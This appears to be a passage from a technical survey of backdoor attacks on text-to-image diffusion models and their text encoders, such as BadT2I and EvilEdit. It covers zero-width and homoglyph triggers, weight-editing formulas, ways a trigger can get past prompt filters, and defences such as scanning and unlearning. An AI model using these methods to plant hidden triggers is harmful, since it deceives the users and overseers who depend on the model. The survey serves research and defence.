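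The 2022 experiments also left open whether the attack would work on other text encoders. *Tuning Just Enough* tests the attack on Stable Diffusion 3, using the same two losses and the same Cyrillic "o". That model has three text encoders: CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL, a much larger language model. The table shows the fewest encoders the attacker had to alter to match the results of altering all three.

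| Target | Encoders the attacker must alter | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole prompt | All three | 98% |
| Replace an object | CLIP-G | 100% |
| Add a style | Both CLIP encoders | 99.6% |
| Replace an action | Both CLIP encoders | 76% |

With only the two CLIP encoders altered, replacing the whole prompt worked 70% of the time. A clean T5-XXL therefore offers some protection against whole-prompt replacement, but none against swapping a dog for a cat. Replacing an action was difficult even with all three encoders altered, perhaps because the denoiser also affects how the objects in a picture interact. The tests of whole prompts and styles used only 50 captions, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

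The three encoders have 5.6 billion weights in total, but an attacker doesn't have to train them all. The researchers got similar success rates by training small adapters with less than 0.2% as many weights.

### Scanning prompts for foreign letters

The obvious defence is to check each prompt for non-Latin characters before the model receives it. Struppek and colleagues think this could catch homoglyphs but would probably miss other triggers, such as emoji and acronyms. A scan for letters from other alphabets would miss emoji. A stricter scan could block them, but no character check can catch a trigger like "male", which contains only ordinary letters.

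Accented letters are another difficulty. The paper's list of possible triggers includes "ô", the letter in the "phôto" example from *BlackMirror*. Unicode classes it as a Latin letter, and French users need it.

In the homoglyph paper, Struppek and colleagues suggest that a service could block prompts with foreign characters, warn the user, or replace look-alikes with their Latin equivalents. They acknowledge that such measures would generally rule out non-Latin input. People could not enter a name or place in their own script, even if it has no Latin spelling. A warning seems least harmful, because a user who deliberately typed a Russian name can ignore it, and a user who copied an English prompt learns that something is wrong with the prompt.

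Homoglyph unlearning is a proposed method for training the encoder to ignore look-alike letters. It uses the same teacher-student setup as the backdoor attack. The student learns to give a prompt with a foreign "o" the same embedding that the teacher gives to the ordinary spelling. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, unlearning five homoglyphs removed nearly all the cultural bias and raised FID only from 17.05 to 17.22.

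The same training might overwrite a backdoor that uses one of those letters, but the researchers tested it only on bias in a clean encoder. The defender would also have to include the attacker's letter in the training without knowing which one it is. A defender who has a trustworthy copy of the original encoder can use that instead.

Struppek and colleagues expected methods that examine activity inside the model to work better against triggers that a scan can't recognise. They left developing these methods to later work.

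### Erasing concepts with the same training

An attribute backdoor can also make a model safer. The trigger is a word whose effect the model's owner wants to remove, and the target is an empty text. Struppek and colleagues did this with words associated with nudity. The altered encoder processed the prompt as if those words weren't there, and the model stopped producing explicit pictures in response to them.

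This works only for the chosen words. The researchers warn that a prompt about taking a shower might still produce nudity, because it implies nudity without naming it. The denoiser can still draw everything it could before, so any description that the training didn't cover may still produce the content.

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, applied the idea to people's names. They trained CLIP's text encoder to treat a name such as "Joe Biden" as a neutral word such as "human". They tested this with an attack that shows CLIP photographs of a person and a list of possible names. If CLIP picks the right name, its training data probably included that person. The attack succeeded for everyone in the test before the change and for nobody afterwards, even when the researchers removed 64 names at once. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage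 point.

The researchers also altered the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that the model no longer drew the actor Adam Sandler when given his name. But they expect other references to a person, such as "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger, to still produce images of that person. With this method, the owner doesn't have to distribute a list of banned names with the model, which would itself reveal private information.

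Later researchers developed stronger ways to erase concepts through the text encoder. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024) trains the encoder against prompts designed to bring the erased content back. The trained encoder also works in other models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DreamShaper. *TEA* (2026), a method for aligning text encoders, erased nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

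An attacker can also try to protect a concept from erasure by linking it to a secret trigger beforehand. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Rickrolling method. It found that changing only the text encoder had a modest effect against some erasure techniques, while backdoors deeper in the model survived much better.

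## An invisible character in the image generator: BadT2I

BadT2I, an attack that Zhai and colleagues presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2023, puts the backdoor in the denoiser, the only part of the model it trains. The text encoder is unchanged, so a user who compares it with a trusted copy will find no difference, and replacing it with a clean one won't remove the backdoor.

This choice restricts which triggers can work. The encoder embeds a triggered prompt just as it would in a clean model, so the trigger must already change the embedding for the denoiser to learn to respond to it. In Rickrolling the Artist, the attacker could instead train the encoder to give the trigger any meaning.

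### A character with no width

The researchers wanted a trigger that is hard to notice and barely affects the meaning of the prompt. They chose the zero-width space (U+200B), which marks possible line breaks in scripts that don't put visible spaces between words, such as Khmer. It takes up no room on screen, so adding it to the start of a prompt doesn't change how the prompt looks. But software stores it like any other character, and CLIP's tokenizer can turn it into a token.

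Attacks on language models had already used such characters. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) identified 24 zero-width characters as possible triggers for models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The attack hid one of these characters inside a word, which made the whole word unknown to the model. It succeeded more than 99% of the time on each of three sets of reviews. BadT2I puts the character at the front of the prompt instead, so the words after it keep their usual tokens.

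The position probably helps the attacker too, since a character at the very front can slightly change the embedding of every word after it.

In *BadT2I*, the public code for the attack, zhaisf notes that the tokenizer ignores the zero-width space unless a certain text-cleaning package is present. An attacker who releases a model can't control whether a victim has this package, so the same model and prompt could produce the target on one computer and an ordinary picture on another. The suggested substitute, a rare string of letters, works without the package but is visible.

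### Pasting in a patch

The target of the pixel attack is a small fixed image in the upper left corner of the picture. It measures 128 by 128 pixels, a sixteenth of the picture's area at the model's usual output size. The researchers tried a detailed landscape, a simple image with the letter M, and a line drawing of a smiling face.

To train the backdoor, they paste the patch into ordinary pictures and add the trigger to the captions. The denoiser then learns from these pairs in the normal way:

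$$L_{\text{pixel}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{p,t},t,c_{tr})-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_{p,t}$ is the compressed picture with the patch and added noise $\epsilon$, and $c_{tr}$ is the embedding of the caption with the trigger. This is the usual denoising loss with altered data. The attacker must supply real examples of the patch because the original model has never learned to draw that exact patch from any prompt.

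The utility loss keeps the altered copy close to the frozen original denoiser, $\hat\epsilon$, on clean prompts:

$$L_{\text{utility}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The total loss is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{utility}}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. All three BadT2I attacks combine their losses this way, with a different backdoor loss for each type of target.

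### Turning a dog into a cat

The object attack replaces one object in the picture with another. In the paper's example, the prompt is "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella" with the trigger in front, and the backdoored model is meant to draw a cat sitting in the umbrella.

To teach the model this, Zhai and colleagues take pictures of cats, replace "cat" with "dog" in the captions, and add the trigger. The rest of each caption still fits its picture, and changing a word is much less work than collecting pictures of dogs and editing a cat into each one.

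Ordinary training on these pairs would have a drawback. The researchers used only 250 pictures of cats, and a denoiser that learned directly from so few might memorise those particular cats and backgrounds. They therefore have it learn from the frozen original. Both networks receive the same noisy picture of a cat, but the original gets the true caption and the altered copy gets the relabelled one:

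$$L_{\text{object}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_{b,t},t,c_{b\Rightarrow a,tr})-\hat\epsilon(z_{b,t},t,c_b)\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_{b,t}$ is the noisy cat picture, $c_b$ is the embedding of its true caption, and $c_{b\Rightarrow a,tr}$ is the embedding of the same caption with "dog" in place of "cat" and the trigger added. The copy learns to respond to the triggered dog caption as the original model responds to the cat caption.

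The original model has already learned about cats from a huge number of pictures, so its predictions carry more general knowledge than 250 examples could. Relabelling also ensures that the pictures and captions it receives always match. If the researchers had used pictures of dogs, the original model would have had to predict the noise in them with captions that mentioned a cat.

The utility loss uses another 250 pairs, this time pictures of dogs with their ordinary captions, so that "dog" without the trigger still produces a dog. The attack needs 500 image-caption pairs in all, which the researchers filtered from the public LAION-Aesthetics collection. They used the same method to turn motorbikes into bicycles.

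The training captions for this backdoor contained "dog" and "dogs" but never "puppy". When the researchers added the trigger to a prompt about a puppy, the model still drew a kitten. They conclude that the backdoor works on meanings and doesn't just map one word to another. This is probably because the untouched encoder gives "puppy" an embedding related to that of "dog", and the denoiser responds to both similarly. The paper illustrates the effect with a sample picture and gives no rate, so it isn't clear how reliably it occurs or how far it extends. A breed name such as "poodle" might also work. If so, the backdoor covers more prompts without extra work, but the attacker has less control over which ones.

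### Adding a style

The style attack adds a look to the whole picture. The researchers tried three: black and white photo, watercolour painting and oil painting. The loss again makes the copy imitate the original:

$$L_{\text{style}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{tr})-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{\text{style}})\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

The copy receives the caption with the trigger ($c_{tr}$), and the original receives the same caption with a phrase such as "black and white photo" added at the end ($c_{\text{style}}$). The copy learns to respond to the invisible character as the original responds to the phrase. This attack can use any general collection of captioned images, because the original can apply a style to any subject.

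The style attack can't teach the model a style that the original model can't draw, and the object attack has the same limit. Zhai and colleagues criticised attacks on the text encoder for their limited control over the picture, but of their own three attacks, only the pixel version clearly goes beyond what the original model could produce from a text prompt.

### Where and when the trigger acts

The researchers mapped which parts of the picture the trigger's token influenced most, using the prompt "A dog runs across the field". In the pixel attack, the token's attention was concentrated on the corner with the patch. In the style attack, it spread over the whole picture. In the object attack, it focused on the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. The word "dog" still seems to produce an animal running across a field, and the trigger changes the details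 that make it a dog.

In *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested when the trigger takes effect during generation. They switched between a triggered prompt and its clean version while the model was generating a single picture. The result followed whichever prompt the denoiser had received in the early steps, even when it had received the other one for most of the process. At the start the picture is almost pure noise, so the denoiser has little besides the prompt to guide it. Later, the emerging picture determines most of what follows.

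### What the tests found

The 2023 tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and captions from MS-COCO. The pixel attack took less than two hours to train on four data-centre graphics processors, and the other two attacks needed four times as many training steps. All three attacks need far more computation than Rickrolling the Artist, but very little compared with training an image generator from scratch.

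| Target | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 12.97 |
| Patch: landscape | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Object: dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object: motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style: black and white photo | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Style: watercolour painting | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Style: oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

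The patches were clearly the easiest targets. The success rates for objects and styles are too close to rank, partly because the classifiers that counted successes made mistakes. The object classifier, trained on real photographs, was right a little over 90% of the time, and the patch and style classifiers were right over 95% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues think patches work better because a diffusion model learns information about pixels faster than information about meaning. It probably also helps that the patch is identical in every picture, while each cat has to fit its own scene. Lin and colleagues suggest another explanation, that a backdoor is easier to train when the target doesn't conflict with the prompt. A picture of a dog can include a patch or have a different style, but a cat has to replace the dog. The 2023 results give this explanation little support, since styles did no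 better than objects. But it fits the retest by Lin and colleagues well, where the black-and-white style succeeded 91.3% of the time and the swap from dog to cat usually failed.

The FID values hardly differ from the original model's, and for the object attacks they are slightly better. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the backdoors preserve the model's usefulness, which is probably right about general picture quality, but individual pictures change. Lin and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.31 between the clean pictures of the original and the altered model for the pixel attack, and 0.21 to 0.22 for the other two. Another attack in their benchmark, which alters almost none of the model, scored 0.006. These changes wouldn't reveal the backdoor to an ordinary user, who has no original picture to compare with.

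One denoiser can also hold several backdoors. The researchers trained a patch, an object swap and a style into the same model, each triggered by its own rare string of letters. The success rates were 98.1%, 61.8% and 72.9%, close to those of models with a single backdoor, and the FID was 13.49.

It is less certain how long a backdoor lasts if the victim trains the model further. The landscape patch survived well in the researchers' own test, but in *Trigger without Trace* the success rate of a BadT2I backdoor fell from 65.5% to 12%.

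### Filtering out the trigger

Zhai and colleagues tested the attack against ONION, a filter that uses a language model to find words that seem out of place and deletes them before the prompt reaches the image generator. At its strictest setting, ONION reduced the success rate of the landscape patch from 97.8% to 17.8%, but it also deleted many words that users would want, and FID rose from 13.00 to 18.86. A milder setting left the success rate at 82.2% and still raised FID to 14.56.

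This shows that ONION is a poor defence for image generators, but a simple rule could still delete the zero-width space from every prompt without harming prompts in English. An attacker who expects such a rule needs a trigger that a filter can't safely delete, such as an ordinary word.

### The trouble with ordinary words

The researchers tested whether common words could work as a trigger by using the phrase "I love diffusion" to make a patch appear in generated images. They began with plain poisoning, pairing captions that contained the phrase with pictures that contained the patch in the training data. The backdoor worked, but the patch also appeared when a prompt contained only some of the phrase's words.

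This happened because every training picture whose caption contained the phrase also contained the patch. The word "love" alone therefore predicted the patch almost as well as the whole phrase did, so training did little to make the model depend on the other words.

Yang, Lin and colleagues had found the same problem in a language model that classifies film reviews (*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, 2021). Their trigger was a 14-word sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema the previous weekend. The full sentence changed the classification of 96% of reviews. The fragment "I have watched this movie with my friends", which a reviewer might well write, did so in 94%, while a fragment about the nearby cinema worked in only 40%. The researchers found that the model's attention was concentrated on the trigger's words, and that a fragment still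 received a large share of it.

Both papers fix this by training with counterexamples. Zhai and colleagues changed the captions in the utility loss so that some began with only some of the trigger's words and others contained the whole phrase somewhere other than the beginning. They trained the model to draw what the original model would have drawn for these captions. Afterwards, the patch appeared only when the whole phrase came at the beginning of the prompt.

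The evidence for this is a set of sample pictures, without a false trigger rate. The comparison also seems to change two things at once, since the plain method had no utility loss, so the counterexamples may not explain all of the improvement. Yang and colleagues offer more support. Their attack also relies on counterexamples, and it had much lower false trigger rates than existing attacks and a comparable success rate. But it also differed from those attacks by altering only the numbers that represent the trigger words.

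Longer triggers could require too many counterexamples. A phrase of $n$ different words has $2^n-2$ incomplete combinations, which is 6 for "I love diffusion" but 16,382 for a sentence of 14 words. Yang and colleagues avoid most of these by training only on combinations that lack a single word. If the model doesn't react when one word is missing, it is unlikely to react when several are.

A trigger made of ordinary words therefore looks natural but is less precise. *BadNL* lists both qualities among its requirements for a good trigger, which should avoid rare words and overlap as little as possible with clean text. These requirements conflict because common words appear often in clean text. The zero-width space avoids this conflict only because people can't see it.

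In their 2025 paper, Zhai and colleagues trained the pixel backdoor with two triggers and measured how often the patch appeared with and without each one. With the zero-width space, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time, and the patch never appeared for clean prompts. With the sentence "I like this photo." it succeeded every time, but the patch also appeared for 7% of clean prompts. At that rate, a person who made 20 pictures would have about a three-in-four chance of finding an unexplained patch in at least one of them. However, the researchers' own detector recognised the sentence less reliably than the invisible character, which is an advantage for the attacker.

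## A direct edit to the weights: EvilEdit and its successors

Training a backdoor into a denoiser takes hours because it adjusts the weights through many small corrections. *EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calculates the weights from a formula instead. It changes only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the cross-attention matrices that produce the keys and values. The attack needs no pictures, captions or training and takes about a second on one consumer graphics card.

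The trigger can be an ordinary phrase. In the main experiment, "beautiful cat" makes the model draw a zebra, while "beautiful" and "cat" should keep their usual meanings when used separately. In another example, "stop sign" produces a speed limit sign. Anyone looking at the picture would notice the wrong sign, but a company generating thousands of pictures to train a traffic-sign recogniser might not look at them.

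### From correcting a model to planting a backdoor

The formula comes from model editing, which changes what a trained model associates with a concept without retraining it. Orgad and colleagues had developed TIME, which edits an image generator's cross-attention weights to change what it produces by default for a concept. UCE, by Gandikota and colleagues, can edit several concepts at once while protecting others. A model's owner could use such tools to correct a bias.

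Attackers can use these editing methods too. *BadEdit* (2024) had already planted backdoors in language models by editing their weights, using only 15 examples. EvilEdit applies the idea to image generators and needs no examples. Chen and colleagues, whose triggers are defined by meaning, also alter cross-attention weights, but through training instead of a direct edit.

Editing these matrices is enough because the denoiser receives the prompt only as keys and values. If the edit makes "beautiful cat" produce the keys and values that "zebra" produced before, the denoiser draws a zebra. Wang, Guo and colleagues checked this with "cat" as the trigger and "gun" as the target, using 80 sentence templates. After the edit, the values for the "cat" prompts lay among those for the "gun" prompts, and the pictures shifted in the same way.

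### The edit in its simplest form

Let $c$ be the embedding of the trigger and $t$ the embedding of the target, and treat each as a single list of numbers. $W$ is one of the original matrices and $W^*$ is its replacement. The attacker wants the new matrix to convert the trigger into what the old matrix made of the target, with as little change to the weights as possible:

$$\min_{W^*}\;\lVert W^*c-Wt\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert^2$$

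The first term has the same purpose as the backdoor loss in the trained attacks. The second is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries, scaled by $\lambda$. This second term replaces the utility loss, but it only limits changes to the weights and doesn't measure how the model responds to a clean prompt.

The expression is quadratic in $W^*$, so its minimum is where the derivative is zero:

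$$(W^*c-Wt)\,c^T+\lambda(W^*-W)=0$$

If $\Delta=W^*-W$ is the change to the matrix, this becomes

$$\lambda\Delta=\big(W(t-c)-\Delta c\big)\,c^T$$

The right-hand side is a column of numbers multiplied by $c^T$, so $\Delta$ must have the form $u\,c^T$. Substituting this and solving for $u$ gives $u=W(t-c)/(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)$, and therefore

$$W^*=W+\frac{W(t-c)\,c^T}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

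The attacker repeats the calculation for every key and value matrix in the denoiser.

A two-dimensional example shows what the edit does to other prompts. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged, with $c=(1,0)$, $t=(0,1)$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The new matrix is then

$$W^*=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0.91&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
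|---|---|---|
| Trigger, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| Target, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Another prompt, (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) |

The trigger moves 91% of the way to the target. The input (0, 1) doesn't change because it is perpendicular to the trigger. The third prompt doesn't contain the trigger, but its vector points partly in the trigger's direction, so the edit removes most of its first component and enlarges the second.

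For any input $x$, the change in the output is

$$W^*x-Wx=\frac{c\cdot x}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W(t-c)$$

The edit shifts every prompt in the same direction, from the trigger towards the target. The size of the shift is proportional to $c\cdot x$, the prompt's overlap with the trigger, so side effects grow with that overlap. A prompt about kittens is probably at more risk than one about bridges. Side effects also grow with the distance between trigger and target, since $W(t-c)$ is then larger.

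A larger $\lambda$ weakens both the backdoor and its side effects. When Wang, Guo and colleagues varied $\lambda$ over a millionfold range, the success rate changed relatively little, but the smallest value ruined the model's clean pictures. The simple formula doesn't predict this damage, because its change to the matrix levels off as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The damage probably occurs because the real text encoder produces a separate embedding for each token, and the edit has to fit several of them at once. If two embeddings are nearly alike but need different outputs, only a very large change to the weights can separate them, and only $\lambda$ prevents such a change.

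### Protecting the words inside the trigger

The overlap causes an immediate difficulty for "beautiful cat", because the phrase has a lot in common with "cat". In a test without any protection, either word alone could activate the backdoor. The full version of EvilEdit therefore adds a term for each word in the trigger, with embeddings $p_1,\dots,p_n$:

$$\min_{W^*}\;\lVert W^*c-Wt\rVert^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W^*p_i-Wp_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert^2$$

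The new terms penalise any change in how the matrix converts those words. The solution is still a single formula:

$$W^*=\Big(Wtc^T+\sum_i Wp_ip_i^T+\lambda W\Big)\Big(cc^T+\sum_i p_ip_i^T+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The researchers call the list of protected words a whitelist. It can work because CLIP's encoder takes earlier words into account, so "cat" has a slightly different embedding after "beautiful" than it has alone. In the sample pictures, the protected model drew an ordinary cat and an ordinary beautiful flower.

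The whitelist has the same purpose as BadT2I's counterexamples, but it covers only single words. Single words are the only incomplete forms of a two-word trigger, but a three-word trigger also contains three pairs of words, which the whitelist leaves out.

Protecting one prompt can also distort another. If the whitelist in the two-dimensional example includes (0.6, 0.8), that prompt moves only to (0.53, 0.87), and the trigger still reaches (0.13, 0.87). But (0, 1), which the simple edit left alone, now moves to (0.56, 0.44). That point is also the target, so a user who asked for the target by name would get something else. The edit has very little freedom in two dimensions, but the embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.5 have 768 numbers for each token, so a single edit can protect a few words with much less effect on other prompts.

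The target can also be a picture that is hard to describe in words. In that case, Wang, Guo and colleagues first use Textual Inversion, an existing method that keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for an embedding that reproduces a given picture. They then use that embedding as $t$. The search adds about five minutes.

### What the tests found

The researchers compared EvilEdit with earlier attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

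| Attack | Success rate | FID on clean prompts | LPIPS | Time | Weights altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 16.16 | 0 | – | – |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 98.4% | 17.11 | 0.20 | 64 seconds | 123 million |
| BadT2I | 47.5% | 16.52 | 0.22 | 12.2 hours | 860 million |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 16.29 | 0.16 | 1 second | 19 million |

The 19 million weights make up 2.2% of the denoiser. The LPIPS of 0.16 is the lowest of the three attacks, but clean pictures still changed, as the overlap formula predicts.

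The perfect success rate comes from 1,000 pictures generated from one prompt, "a photo of a beautiful cat", with only the starting noise varied. This shows that the backdoor doesn't depend on the noise, but not how well it works in other prompts. The paper includes sample pictures from longer prompts with the trigger phrase in various positions, but gives no success rate for them.

EvilEdit had lower success rates in later tests with other prompts. *REDEditing* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used 100 prompts with ten starting noises each, and EvilEdit turned a cat into a zebra 82.0% of the time. Its success rates for turning a dog into a cat were lower still in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues. The encoder may explain part of the decline, because EvilEdit calculates its edit from the trigger phrase alone. In a longer prompt, the earlier words alter the trigger's embedding, so the embedding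 no longer matches $c$ exactly.

The two papers' results differ more on damage to clean pictures. Guo and colleagues measured an FID of 45.5 after EvilEdit, compared with 19.5 for the clean model, while Wang, Guo and colleagues had found almost no difference. The trigger may be part of the reason, because the later test used the single word "cat", which left EvilEdit with no whitelist. But other attacks also scored badly in that test, with an FID of 46.5 for BadT2I and 30.1 for Rickrolling the Artist. The test conditions therefore seem to have made every attack look more damaging, so the figures are more useful for comparing attacks than for judging EvilEdit on its own.

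### Changing what goes with the animal

Guo and colleagues object that EvilEdit treats a concept in isolation. If the trigger is "cat" and the target is "zebra", the prompt "A man feeds a cat" may produce a zebra, but the edit doesn't adapt the rest of the scene. The man might feed the zebra in a way that makes sense only for a cat, which could make a user suspicious.

Their method, REDEditing, therefore edits related facts along with the animal. A language model lists matching attributes of the two concepts. For example, cats like fish and zebras like grass, so the edit makes the phrase about the cat's food produce the keys and values of the phrase about the zebra's food. The method solves for up to 20 such pairs together. Another term keeps the matrix's output for the target concept unchanged, so that a request for a zebra still works. A further adjustment is meant to separate the edit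 from what the model had originally learned about the trigger.

REDEditing succeeded 91.3% of the time and had an FID of 25.3, compared with 82.0% and 45.5 for EvilEdit. The paper reports the higher success rate as an 11% improvement, which is a relative figure; the difference is 9.3 percentage points. It also states that FID differs from the clean model's by less than 1.3%, but its table shows a 30% rise.

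They then added the parts one at a time to see which mattered. Editing the related attributes and keeping the target unchanged together accounted for half of the gain in success rate and most of the reduction in FID. The success rate doesn't measure whether the scene makes sense, though, and the main evidence for that is a set of sample pictures.

On Stable Diffusion XL, the success rate was 84.6% but FID was 92.1. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the stricter filtering of that model's training data, which might explain poor results for violent or sexual targets but not why ordinary pictures would get worse.

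### How little of the model has to change

EvilEdit alters a small share of the weights in every cross-attention layer. Guo and colleagues tested whether REDEditing could work with fewer edits. Editing only the keys reduced its success rate from 91.3% to 78.4%, and editing only the values reduced it to 85.9%. The rate fell to 32.2% when they edited only the last cross-attention layer and 24.6% when they edited only the first. They explain that the unedited layers still supply the original meaning, so the picture becomes a meaningless mixture.

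*BadBlocks* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion for a trained attack. It alters 18 million weights, about as many as EvilEdit, but all are in the blocks that enlarge the picture near the end of the denoiser. The final block is the most important. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on each of three models. Training needed 5.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 18.5 for BadT2I, and one pass through the data took 1.4 hours instead of 7.5. Altering more blocks didn't reliably help, and altering too many weakened the backdoor.

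The two results are compatible because the targets differ. *BadBlocks* measures success by how closely the output matches a given target image, and a late block can learn to produce a fixed image almost regardless of what the earlier layers contribute. Turning a cat into a zebra in any scene requires changing the word's meaning in every layer that uses it. *BadBlocks* also trains layers in the block other than cross-attention, and no single kind of layer was enough to create the backdoor.

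Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend this to the denoising process in *STEDiff*. They found that the corrections made while training a backdoor accumulate abnormally in certain weights, which they call the enrichment phenomenon, and that only a limited set of time steps matters for planting the backdoor. An attack designed around both findings was up to 15 times as fast and used 82% less graphics memory. A detector that used the same traces recognised up to 99.8% of backdoors.

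The result for time steps fits the finding by Zhai, Li and colleagues that BadT2I's trigger acts mainly in the early steps. The figures in *STEDiff* are best cases, and a trained attack is still slow compared with an edit. Even with the full speed-up, BadT2I would take about 49 minutes, down from the 12.2 hours that Wang, Guo and colleagues measured.

### When several backdoors share a model

Wang, Guo and colleagues edited five backdoors into one model, using triggers such as "cf cat", which produces a banana, and "tq dog", which produces a zebra. The success rate was still 99.5%, but with each added backdoor, images from prompts without a trigger differed more from the original model's. The researchers acknowledge that enough backdoors would make the model unusable.

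In that test, one attacker planted all five at once, so the formula could account for every trigger. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when attackers don't coordinate. People often alter a shared model and upload it again, so a model could collect backdoors from several sources. The researchers simulated eight attackers who used the same method one after another, each on the model the previous one had altered. Together they planted between 50 and 500 backdoors, each of which replaced one concept with another.

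In the table, clean accuracy is the share of pictures from clean prompts that match their prompts. It was 100% for the original model. Hydra is the researchers' own attack.

| Backdoors | EvilEdit: success / clean accuracy | Rickrolling the Artist: success / clean accuracy | Hydra: success / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.3% / 60.1% | 74.2% / 91.3% | 98.8% / 98.3% |
| 150 | 56.3% / 40.8% | 60.3% / 90.7% | 97.6% / 98.6% |
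| 250 | 38.6% / 45.3% | 66.3% / 91.3% | 98.5% / 97.9% |
| 500 | 25.8% / 22.4% | 62.7% / 80.8% | 97.5% / 96.6% |

EvilEdit's FID also rose from 40.1 with 50 backdoors to 80.9 with 500, compared with 18.7 for the clean model. The percentages are rough because people judged only 100 pictures per model, with one judge per picture, but EvilEdit's decline is far too large to be chance. The paper lists identical EvilEdit results for three datasets, so these count as one measurement.

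Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the collapse "implosion", a term from earlier research on models that had learned too many contradictory concepts. They say it can happen when different attackers tie the same word to incompatible targets, or when the attention patterns of different concepts overlap, so that the model links parts of the picture to the wrong words.

For EvilEdit, the edit formula leads to a similar explanation. Suppose a second attacker adds a trigger $c_2$ with target $t_2$ to a matrix $W_1$ that already contains a backdoor for $c_1$. The second edit changes the first trigger's output by

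$$\frac{c_2\cdot c_1}{\lVert c_2\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W_1(t_2-c_2)$$

If the triggers are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the second edit moves the first trigger's output 60% as far as it moves the second's, in a direction unrelated to the first attacker's target. Only perpendicular triggers avoid this interference, and embeddings of 768 numbers have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Hundreds of triggers, each with its own protected words, soon use these up. The second attacker also takes the target's meaning from $W_1$, which the first attacker may already have distorted.

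Rickrolling the Artist preserved the model's behavior on clean prompts much better than the weight edit did, probably because its training includes a utility loss on ordinary captions. The edit has only a short whitelist for this purpose.

Hydra reduces the interference by choosing rare words as triggers and preferring those that disturb other concepts least. It then trains both the text encoder and the denoiser, partly on examples where a trigger appears beside an unrelated subject and the picture stays normal. With random triggers instead, the success rate was still 92.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 45.3%. This supports the idea that overlap between triggers and other concepts causes much of the damage.

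In a final test, the researchers planted backdoors with six methods in succession and measured how well the first one survived. Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2% after the five other attacks. EvilEdit and Rickrolling the Artist often lost much more. Any one model is unlikely to be attacked six times in a row, but the result means an attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular model can't count on it still working after other people have altered and shared that model.

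## Backdoors carried by small add-on files

An attacker can avoid some of this interference by putting the backdoor in an add-on file instead of the shared model. People load add-ons for things a general model can't do, such as drawing their own dog or imitating an obscure painter. Personalization means teaching a model such a subject or style from a few pictures, and the three usual methods change different parts of the model.

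Textual Inversion teaches the model one new word. Training adds an entry to the text encoder's vocabulary and adjusts only that entry's embedding, using the usual denoising loss. EvilEdit also uses Textual Inversion for targets that are hard to describe.

DreamBooth leaves the vocabulary unchanged and retrains the denoiser. Its training captions combine a rare string with the name of a general category, as in "a photo of a [V] dog", so the model learns to connect "[V] dog" with one particular dog.

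A LoRA adapter stores a small change to the model's weight matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

$B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. Their shared dimension, the rank, determines the size of the file. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have only 12,288.

*Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a Textual Inversion file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about 30 kilobytes, while a DreamBooth model is more than 5 gigabytes. LoRA adapters are in between. DreamBooth produces a whole model rather than a small add-on, but the first attack through personalization used it alongside Textual Inversion.

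### A few mismatched photos

Personalization connects a word with a few photos, and the training program doesn't check that they match. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues exploited this in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (AAAI 2024) by pairing four to six photos of one object with captions that named another. If the photos show a pink backpack and the captions contain "[V] dog", the model learns to draw that backpack when a prompt contains "[V] dog".

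The target can be one particular object, whereas BadT2I's object attack produces a cat but not a specific one. The researchers argue that this makes the attack more harmful, because a picture of a recognisable politician is more damaging than one of an unspecified person.

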